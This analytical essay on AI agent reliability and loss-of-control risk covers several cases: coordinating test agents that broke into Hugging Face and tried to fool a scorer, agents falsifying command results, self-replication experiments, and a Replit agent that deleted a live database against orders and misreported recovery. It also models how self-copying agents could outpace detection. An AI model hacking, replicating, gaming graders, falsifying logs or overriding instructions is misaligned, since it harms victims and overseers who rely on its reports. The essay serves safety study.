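Suppose an attack has five stages, and each agent has a 1 percent chance of getting through each one. An agent working alone has a one in ten billion chance of completing the attack. If 500 agents try each stage independently and share every success, the group's chance is about 97 percent. The true benefit is probably smaller, because most of the agents used the same model and would tend to get stuck in the same places. If each stage had a 20 percent chance of being too hard for all of them, the group's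 chance would fall to about 32 percent.

One agent's failure also did little harm to the group, and the others could learn from it. Agents with little computing budget left volunteered for experiments that could end their own runs. One tried to force its environment to restart and never reported back. Within about ten minutes, other agents had posted warnings not to repeat the attempt.

The work could also continue after an agent stopped. The agent that started the message board passed its notes to a second agent, which had the same task and a much larger budget and later coordinated hundreds of agents. When all the main coordinators of the Hugging Face attack stopped on 12 July, the attack slowed but did not end. About 23 hours later, the remaining agents downloaded Hugging Face's private source code.

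### Errors the agents corrected, and one they shared

The agents often corrected one another when events showed that something was wrong:

- An agent claimed to see a regular pattern in the restarts and predicted the next one. The prediction failed, and others quickly rejected the idea.
- Some agents set up automatic messages to report when the scoring program read their flag, then triggered the messages by accident. They apologised and explained the mistake.
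- When an agent responsible for a shared file stopped replying, another announced a countdown, waited for objections and replaced the file itself.
- After one agent accidentally posted under another's name, 19 agents began using digital signatures. At least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

Coordination failed at other times. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to object to a risky plan, then went ahead when nobody answered. Another asked everyone to leave shared files alone, but somebody then changed them.

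**The agents never corrected their most damaging error.** Within hours of setting up the message board, they had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task without carrying out the attack. But after reading the research paper on ExploitGym, they assumed the scorer would examine their records and reject a flag obtained this way. OpenAI was not using such a scorer, so the agents could have had a perfect score by submitting the calculated flags. Instead, they spent days trying to deceive a check that did not exist, and they attacked Hugging Face largely in the hope of learning how the check worked.

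The agents had no external check on this assumption. A run ended when an agent submitted its answer, so no agent could come back and report its score. The automatic messages eventually revealed part of the command that started the scorer, but the reports don't show that any agent learned whether it had passed.

Sharing notes probably made the error harder to avoid. If 100 agents read the paper separately and each has a 60 percent chance of misunderstanding it, about 40 will get it right. If they all adopt the first agent's reading instead, there is a 60 percent chance that all 100 are wrong. The system that solved the Towers of Hanoi avoided this problem by keeping its votes separate.

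Agents also reproduced one another's findings. A second agent repeated the method for reading Hugging Face's files before hundreds of others joined in. This fits the evidence from coding projects, where agents repair errors well if they can run a test and poorly if they can't.

We can't tell from these examples how often the agents corrected errors overall. Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 records, many of them millions of tokens long, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to search and summarise them. The model made mistakes that they did not catch for some time. They also warn that it tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was studying, and may have made the agents' cooperation look more impressive than it was.

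### How late people noticed

The agents reached the internet early on 8 July, and OpenAI began stopping the test on the evening of 19 July. For more than 11 days, nobody at OpenAI corrected them. The investigators found between three and six agents that considered alerting a person, but none that did.

The attack on Hugging Face ended six days before OpenAI intervened. Wijk and colleagues give several reasons why it faded. So many agents stopped at once on 12 July that an outside process had probably shut them down, though the investigators do not identify it. The agents had also found little at Hugging Face that helped them with the scorer. Hugging Face then locked out the remaining agents, about two days after agents first read its files. Its disclosure does not give the exact time the company noticed the attack.

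Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several earlier warning signs. The clearest came on 27 June, when responders traced an alert to agents in an ExploitGym run that were using a message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. According to OpenAI, its incident-response leaders did not grasp the message board's significance even after the service failed in July.

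OpenAI says the monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. The alert would have helped only if the team had then stopped the agents. If, for example, monitoring detects 90 percent of such incidents and staff stop half of those detected, 55 percent will continue.

### An 8 percent rate across many runs

In August 2026 AISI reported on 122 runs in which agents had internet access. The agents took 19 unsanctioned actions across ten of the runs. In the worst case, an agent offered malicious code to a software project, whose maintainer rejected it. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* reports that OpenAI has said incidents involving AISI were separate from the one at Hugging Face.

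Ten of 122 runs is 8.2 percent. With a sample this size, the true rate could plausibly be from 4 to 15 percent. The table shows what these rates would mean if runs were independent.

| Rate per run | At least one such run in 10 | At least one in 100 | Expected number in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 34% | 98% | 400 |
| 8.2% | 57% | over 99.9% | 820 |
| 15% | 80% | practically certain | 1,500 |

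A company that starts thousands of runs should expect unsanctioned actions every day, even though a single run may well have none. The 19 actions were also clustered in 10 runs, whereas we would expect them to be spread over about 18 if they had occurred independently. Perhaps one such action makes another more likely, or some tasks give agents more reason to break the rules.

A rate measured on separate runs can also be far below the rate among agents that communicate. On 11 July, 533 agents were active on the message board during the main part of the attack. At 8 percent, about 44 of them would have joined in, but more than 90 percent did. AISI's tests and OpenAI's differed in other ways, so contact between agents may not explain the whole gap. But the agents often referred in their reasoning to what their "peers" were doing or needed.

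**A harmful action does not always lead to a harmful outcome.** The malicious code in AISI's worst case could do damage through that project only if the maintainer accepted it and somebody ran it. Similarly, agents at OpenAI planted a doctored program where other systems might have loaded it, but OpenAI found no evidence that any did.

But a safeguard that usually works can still fail when there are enough attempts. If one run in 122 offers malicious code to somebody, and maintainers accept 5 percent of these offers, they would accept about four offers over 10,000 runs. These figures are only illustrative, because a single case in 122 runs is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 0.02 to 4.5 percent, and AISI's one rejection is very weak evidence of how often maintainers would say no.

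### A warning, or evidence that people can stop such attacks?

In a personal post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, Cotra called the incident "a major warning shot" that might be the last. The incident supports her view in one important respect, because the agents broke into a real company even though they were individually unreliable and had misunderstood how their test worked. OpenAI writes that the agents completed their objectives, while Wijk and colleagues found that they learned little of use about the scorer. Hugging Face had to rebuild systems and replace credentials whether or not the attack served its purpose.

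The conditions were unusual, however. OpenAI had given the agents impossible tasks, large budgets and some training in working together, and had turned off safeguards that its customers' agents have. When it later repeated this kind of test with the instructions and software it uses in its products, attempts to break into infrastructure fell more than 100-fold. Even at that lower rate, a company that ran enough agents would still see some attempts.

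The incident can also be read as reassuring. The agents were so conspicuous that Hugging Face noticed them and shut them out within days, and Hugging Face and OpenAI could later reconstruct much of what they did. An agent trying to survive on its own for months would have to avoid that kind of attention every day.

But these agents were mostly trying to fool an automated scorer, and the investigators found only rare and weak signs that they wanted to hide from people. More careful agents might be harder to notice. The two reports also disagree about the records people would use to catch such agents. OpenAI says none of the tampering attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see, whereas Wijk and colleagues found falsified command results in at least 96 of the transcripts they received. All the cases they found were small, obvious tests, but they might have missed subtler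 ones.

"Within days" describes Hugging Face's response better than OpenAI's. Agents were leaving one another messages in May, ten weeks before OpenAI stopped the test. A later attack on OpenAI's own systems, not the one on Hugging Face, triggered the alert on 19 July. We know only about the incidents that somebody noticed, so we can't tell from them what share of such activity people catch.

Whether a response within days is fast enough depends on what the agents can do in the meantime. Hugging Face could replace its stolen credentials and rebuild its servers, but it could not undo the copying of its private code.

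## How much reliability different kinds of unsupervised operation need

Whether an agent is reliable enough to work unsupervised depends on its error rate, how many errors the operation can tolerate, what can repair them, and how serious each failure would be. In the Hugging Face attack, hundreds of agents made mistakes for days and the break-in still succeeded, whereas one wrong move out of 1,048,575 would have spoiled the result of the Towers of Hanoi run.

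| Case | What the operation requires | Available correction | Cost of one failure | Observed result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Towers of Hanoi, 20 discs | Every move right | Repeated votes on each move | The whole run | No errors in one run |
| Bun port | All existing tests pass, but a few faults are tolerable | Tests, compiler, reviewing agents, an engineer | A bug to fix later | 19 known faults, all fixed |
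| OpenAI's four-to-eight-hour research tasks | A result the researcher can use | The agent's own checks, or a researcher's help | Some of the researcher's time | 35% succeeded without intervention |
| Vending-Bench 2 | No collapse in a simulated year | Notes and later sales | Lost money, at worst the business | Every run by the ten best models ended with a profit |
| Simulated company network | One success among several attempts | Another attempt | Computing time | Up to 6 of 10 attempts succeeded |
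| Hugging Face attack | One success at each stage | Other agents, shared findings | Usually one agent's run | Agents broke in, and the company later locked them out |

These operations allow very different error rates. A 95 percent chance of solving the Hanoi puzzle requires an error rate, after voting, of no more than about one move in 20 million. If each attempt at the simulated network has a 26 percent chance of success, an attacker with ten independent attempts has a 95 percent chance of succeeding at least once. Over 32 equally hard steps, that allows an error rate of about 4 percent per step.

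GPT-4.1 mini, which solved the puzzle, is much weaker than the models that completed the network attack, but it met the stricter reliability requirement because software could compare its votes on every move.

None of these cases shows that an agent can avoid fatal errors for months while people try to stop it. Vending-Bench 2 lasts a long time, but only in simulation, and nobody in it wants to shut the agent down. The Hugging Face agents faced people who wanted to stop them, but they lost their access within days.

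### A year without a fatal error

Suppose an agent makes one consequential decision an hour, meaning one that could end the whole operation if it goes wrong. That is 8,760 decisions a year. If each has the same independent chance $f$ of being fatal, a 90 percent chance of lasting the year requires

$$(1-f)^{8760} = 0.9, \qquad f \approx \frac{-\ln 0.9}{8760} \approx 0.000012,$$

or about one fatal error in 83,000 decisions. With a consequential decision every minute instead of every hour, the limit would be about one in 5 million.

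Repairing errors greatly relaxes this requirement. If the agent repairs a share $r$ of the errors that would otherwise end the operation, it can make $1/(1-r)$ times as many of them without the operation failing more often.

| Share of serious errors repaired | Allowed rate of serious errors | Serious errors in a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 83,000 decisions | 0.1 |
| 90% | 1 in 8,300 | 1 |
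| 99% | 1 in 830 | 11 |
| 99.9% | 1 in 83 | 105 |

An agent that repairs 99.9 percent of its serious errors can make two a week and still probably last the year. A coding agent can often undo an error by restoring an earlier version, but an agent hiding from its operators cannot undo being found. If 5 percent of its serious errors lead somebody to find it and shut it down, it can make only about two a year and still probably last that long, even if it repairs all the rest.

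Showing that an agent meets such a standard would be hard. To be 95 percent confident that it makes fewer than one fatal error per 83,000 decisions, a tester would have to see about 250,000 decisions in a row without a fatal error. At one decision an hour, that would take a single agent 28 years, so the test would need many agents at once or a fast simulation. The five simulated years per model on Vending-Bench 2 fall far short.

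The requirement is also much lower for anyone who can accept that each agent will probably fail. An agent that averages one fatal error in 3,800 decisions has only a 10 percent chance of lasting a year. But if 22 such agents run independently, there is a 90 percent chance that at least one lasts the year.

### Tests of agents that copy themselves

Published accounts of AI outside human control often involve an agent that copies itself. METR's *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024) describes one such scenario and treats agents that acquire their own resources and evade shutdown as a distinct class of threat. The scenario was about future systems when it was published, and researchers have since tested parts of it.

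In December 2025 AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* reported results on 11 simplified tasks that an agent would need to master, such as buying computing power and passing a bank's identity checks. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 percent of the time, and two models in the summer of 2025 succeeded more than 60 percent of the time. The models did better at obtaining money and computers than at installing themselves on a computer and keeping access to it. AISI thought the models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, where an agent would have to complete all the stages in sequence without anyone noticing. With a 60 percent chance of success at each of four stages, an agent would complete the sequence 13 percent of the time.

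Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) at Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, then tested a whole sequence of steps in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*. They gave agents the address of a deliberately vulnerable server. The agent had to break in and leave behind a working copy of a model and the software that lets it act as an agent. The table leaves out runs in which the model refused.

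| Model | Release | Runs that produced a working copy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 81% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Open-weight | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Open-weight | 33% |

Only the Qwen models copied themselves in the strict sense. The Claude and GPT models had no access to their own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), so they installed a copy of Qwen3.5-122B instead.

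Air and colleagues also tested whether a copy could make further copies. With Qwen3.5-122B, the first model succeeded in 19 percent of runs, its copy in 9 percent and the copy's copy in 6 percent. Each faced a different server, so we can't tell whether the copies were worse or their targets were harder, and the difference between 9 and 6 percent could easily be due to chance. At the last stage, the agents gained full control of the server in 96 percent of runs but seldom got a copy working on it. This matches AISI's finding that models are weakest at the later stages.

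If the agent gets one attempt at each of the three servers, these rates imply about a 1 in 1,000 chance of completing the chain. With 20 independent attempts at each, the chance rises to about 59 percent. In a separate test, Qwen3.6-27B completed a full chain, spreading from one machine to three others across four countries in total, in 2 hours 41 minutes with no human help.

The servers had no defences, and each had the expensive graphics processors a model needs. Air and colleagues think finding suitable machines on the internet would probably be the main obstacle for a real agent. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes a test with another difficulty, an automated process that keeps scaling down the services the agent has deployed.

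An agent that doesn't steal computing power has to pay for it. Air and colleagues estimate that renting a machine that can run Qwen3.6-27B costs $1 to $2 an hour, or roughly $9,000 to $18,000 a year. GPT-6 Astra, the best model on Vending-Bench 2, made a profit in that range, about $15,000 in its simulated year. Qwen3.6-27B would presumably earn much less, and a real business might also earn much less than the simulated one. The agent would also need savings, because without them a late customer payment would leave it unable to pay the rent and end the operation.

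In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (October 2026), Uuk, Koivula and colleagues graded the evidence that AI can copy itself autonomously as "speculative", their lowest grade. The two studies that met their criteria pointed in opposite directions. The grade describes the quality of the evidence, not the probability that AI has this ability, and it covers systems only up to mid-2025, before Claude Opus 4.6. Uuk and colleagues add that responsible researchers may never be able to test the most dangerous abilities under realistic conditions, so the evidence could stay weak even if the ability exists.

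While success rates in these tests rose, companies gave self-copying less weight in their safety policies. According to Air and colleagues, Anthropic stopped counting it in 2026 as an ability that triggers stricter safeguards, and OpenAI moved it to a research category that no longer affects releases.

### Why unreliable copies can form a lasting population

A single agent stops at its first fatal error, but a group of copies can continue as long as new copies appear at least as fast as old ones fail. Francis Galton and Henry Watson studied the same problem in the 1870s, when they asked how likely a family name was to die out.

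Suppose each copy makes a random number of new copies before it fails, with an average of $m$, and that this number follows a Poisson distribution (the usual distribution for a count of independent events). Let $q$ be the chance that the line descended from one copy eventually dies out. If the copy makes $j$ new ones, all $j$ of their lines must die out too, which happens with probability $q^j$. Averaging over the possible values of $j$ gives

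$$q = \sum_{j=0}^{\infty} \frac{e^{-m}m^j}{j!}\,q^j = e^{-m(1-q)}.$$

When $m$ is 1 or less, the only solution is $q = 1$, so the line always dies out. When $m$ is above 1, there is also a smaller solution, which is the correct one.

| Average number of copies made ($m$) | A copy makes none | The line from one copy dies out | The lines from ten copies all die out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 41% | 100% | 100% |
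| 1.1 | 33% | 82% | 14% |
| 1.5 | 22% | 42% | 0.02% |
| 2 | 14% | 20% | practically zero |
| 3 | 5% | 6% | practically zero |

If each copy makes an average of 1.5 more, over a fifth of copies fail before making any, but a line that starts from one copy still has a 58 percent chance of lasting indefinitely. Most of the risk of dying out comes at the beginning. Once there are ten copies, it is very unlikely that all their lines will die out by chance. If the average is 0.9, the line is certain to end, but it can grow first, and it averages ten copies in total, including the original.

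These results depend on the Poisson assumption, under which copies differ only by luck in how many new ones they make. If each copy instead made new ones at a steady rate and faced the same risk of loss every hour, some would fail almost at once, while a few would last long enough to make many copies. With the same average of 1.5 new copies each, the line would die out 67 percent of the time.

To apply the model to the experiment, we can multiply the success rate per attempt by the number of attempts a copy makes before somebody removes it, which gives the average number of new copies it makes. At a 6 percent success rate, a copy needs about 17 attempts to replace itself. Air and colleagues report that each successful copy took 30 to 60 minutes, so 17 attempts might take 8 to 17 hours if suitable targets are available. But if a copy finds only one suitable target a week and somebody removes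 it after 10 days, the average is about 0.09 and the copying will soon stop. The supply of vulnerable machines therefore matters at least as much as the agent's reliability.

### Shared flaws, detection and early failures

In the model, each copy fails independently, but the copies all have the same weights and probably many of the same habits. One software update could close the weakness they all exploit, or one company could block the service they all use. If each generation of copies has a 5 percent chance of an event that removes them all, the line has at most a 60 percent chance of lasting 10 generations and an 8 percent chance of lasting 50. For a 90 percent chance of lasting 100 generations, such events could occur in no more than about one generation in 950. Copying greatly reduces the reliability each agent needs, but the population must still avoid an error that is fatal to every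 copy.

Shared flaws give more protection when the copies are more alike. In Palisade's tests, the agents set up each copy a little differently and transferred the files in several ways, so a defence that recognised one copy might miss another. But every copy ran the same model, so an error in its judgment would affect them all.

Detection lowers the average number of new copies each copy makes, and the spread dies out if that average stays below one. If each copy would otherwise make 1.5 new ones on average, defenders have to remove just over a third of copies before they reproduce. If each would make 14, defenders have to remove about 93 percent in time, and keep doing so until the last line of copies ends. Air and colleagues write that to contain an agent that copies itself "every copy must be disabled", but that is only necessary to stop the spread at once.

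It is unclear whether defenders could act that quickly. In July 2026 AISI noticed unusual data transfers from its own research systems and contained its runaway test agents within about an hour of discovering what they were doing. A copying agent also has to move a lot of data, about 119 gigabytes for Qwen3.5-122B, but companies that work with AI move large models all the time. Air and colleagues cite a median of 10 days for companies to detect an intruder. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on detecting loss of control from public information, suggests that early attempts may leave obvious traces, while more capable agents learn to leave fewer and slow down to avoid notice. However, an agent that slows down makes fewer copies in the same time.

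Fresh copies may also be more likely to fail than an agent that has been working for a while. If the hazard rate really falls during a task, each new copy starts again where the rate is highest. On the Weibull curve, an agent with a 50 percent horizon of 16 hours had about a 3 percent chance of completing a 160-hour project. If ten fresh copies each did a tenth of the project, the chance of all ten succeeding would be only 0.1 percent. However, the hazard rate may only appear to fall because some tasks are easier than others, in which case fresh copies would not have this disadvantage.

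In the branching model, early failures make extinction more likely even if the average number of new copies each copy makes stays the same. If half of all copies fail before making any and the rest make three on average, the overall average is still 1.5, but the line dies out 71 percent of the time instead of 42 percent. Early failures would therefore make a first escape more likely to die out, but would give little protection against an agent that can try again or start with many copies.

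### Unreliability as a danger in itself

The argument so far treats errors as a limit on the harm an agent can do, but an unreliable agent can also do harm by accident. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) expect the failures of advanced AI to look more like "industrial accidents" than like the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal.

They divide a model's error into two parts. Bias is the part that stays the same when the model repeats a task, and variance is the part that changes from one attempt to the next:

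$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}.$$

Hägele and colleagues use "error-incoherence" to mean the share of a model's error that comes from variance rather than bias. It is zero for a model that chooses the same wrong answer every time and high for one whose answers scatter at random. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, usually giving each model at least 30 attempts at each task.

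The longer the models reasoned or acted, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. Long reasoning could be a sign of a hard question, so Hägele and colleagues also compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were more incoherent, though about equally accurate. Larger models were more coherent than smaller ones on easy questions. On the hardest questions they were equally coherent or less so, though that result was noisy.

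Averaging several answers reduced the variance, as in the voting experiments. But an agent usually can't average several actions, because the first one changes the world. Hägele and colleagues argue that variance builds up over a long run unless something corrects it, and that actions in the real world are often irreversible.

Their measure is a share, so it can rise while a model becomes safer.

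| | Bias² | Variance | Total error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older model (invented figures) | 0.80 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 20% |
| Newer model (invented figures) | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 50% |

The newer model is more "incoherent" even though it makes only half as much random error. This supports part of RobertM's complaint, in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, that the paper confuses its technical definition of the word with the ordinary meaning. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the post found it hard to see how agents could be growing more incoherent while METR's time horizons kept getting longer. Both can be true because time horizons depend on how often a model fails, while error-incoherence depends on how its failures are distributed.

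Other critics question the explanation. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* argues that the experiments allow other conclusions, and *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* argues that the paper's measure combines failures with different causes and remedies. Even comparing attempts at the same question doesn't show that long reasoning causes inconsistency, since a model may reason for longer because that attempt has already gone wrong. The models are also from 2025, and none of the tasks resembles weeks of independent work. The hot mess paper is good evidence that failures on long tasks vary between attempts, but it doesn't show that accidents will become more common.

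If failures do vary in this way, an agent gains more from copies and retries, because the attempts don't all fail for the same reason. A group of copies would then be harder to stop, even though the same inconsistency makes each copy a poor long-term planner.

Ordinary agents have already deleted important data by accident. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for software companies, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. He had told the agent to make no further changes, but it deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. The agent then told him that he could not restore the data, but he was able to recover it. Replit's chief executive apologised and said the company would keep the databases that agents use during development separate from live ones.

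Lemkin's case also supports the usual reply that such harm tends to be local and visible. The agent could delete only what it had access to, the owner noticed quickly, and a saved version made the loss temporary. An agent that fails at random also has no reason to hide the damage or stop people from repairing it. The false statement Lemkin's agent made about restoring the data could have made the loss permanent, but only if Lemkin had believed it.

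The reply is convincing about a single accident but less convincing about very large numbers of them, because even rare accidents become frequent over enough runs. A faulty update that reached thousands of agents could also cause many accidents at once. Some damage is also hard to notice. Deleting a database causes an immediate failure, but changing a few account numbers may leave everything apparently working. Backups that the agent has no permission to alter protect against both, but in the second case only if somebody notices the error before newer backups replace the last good one.
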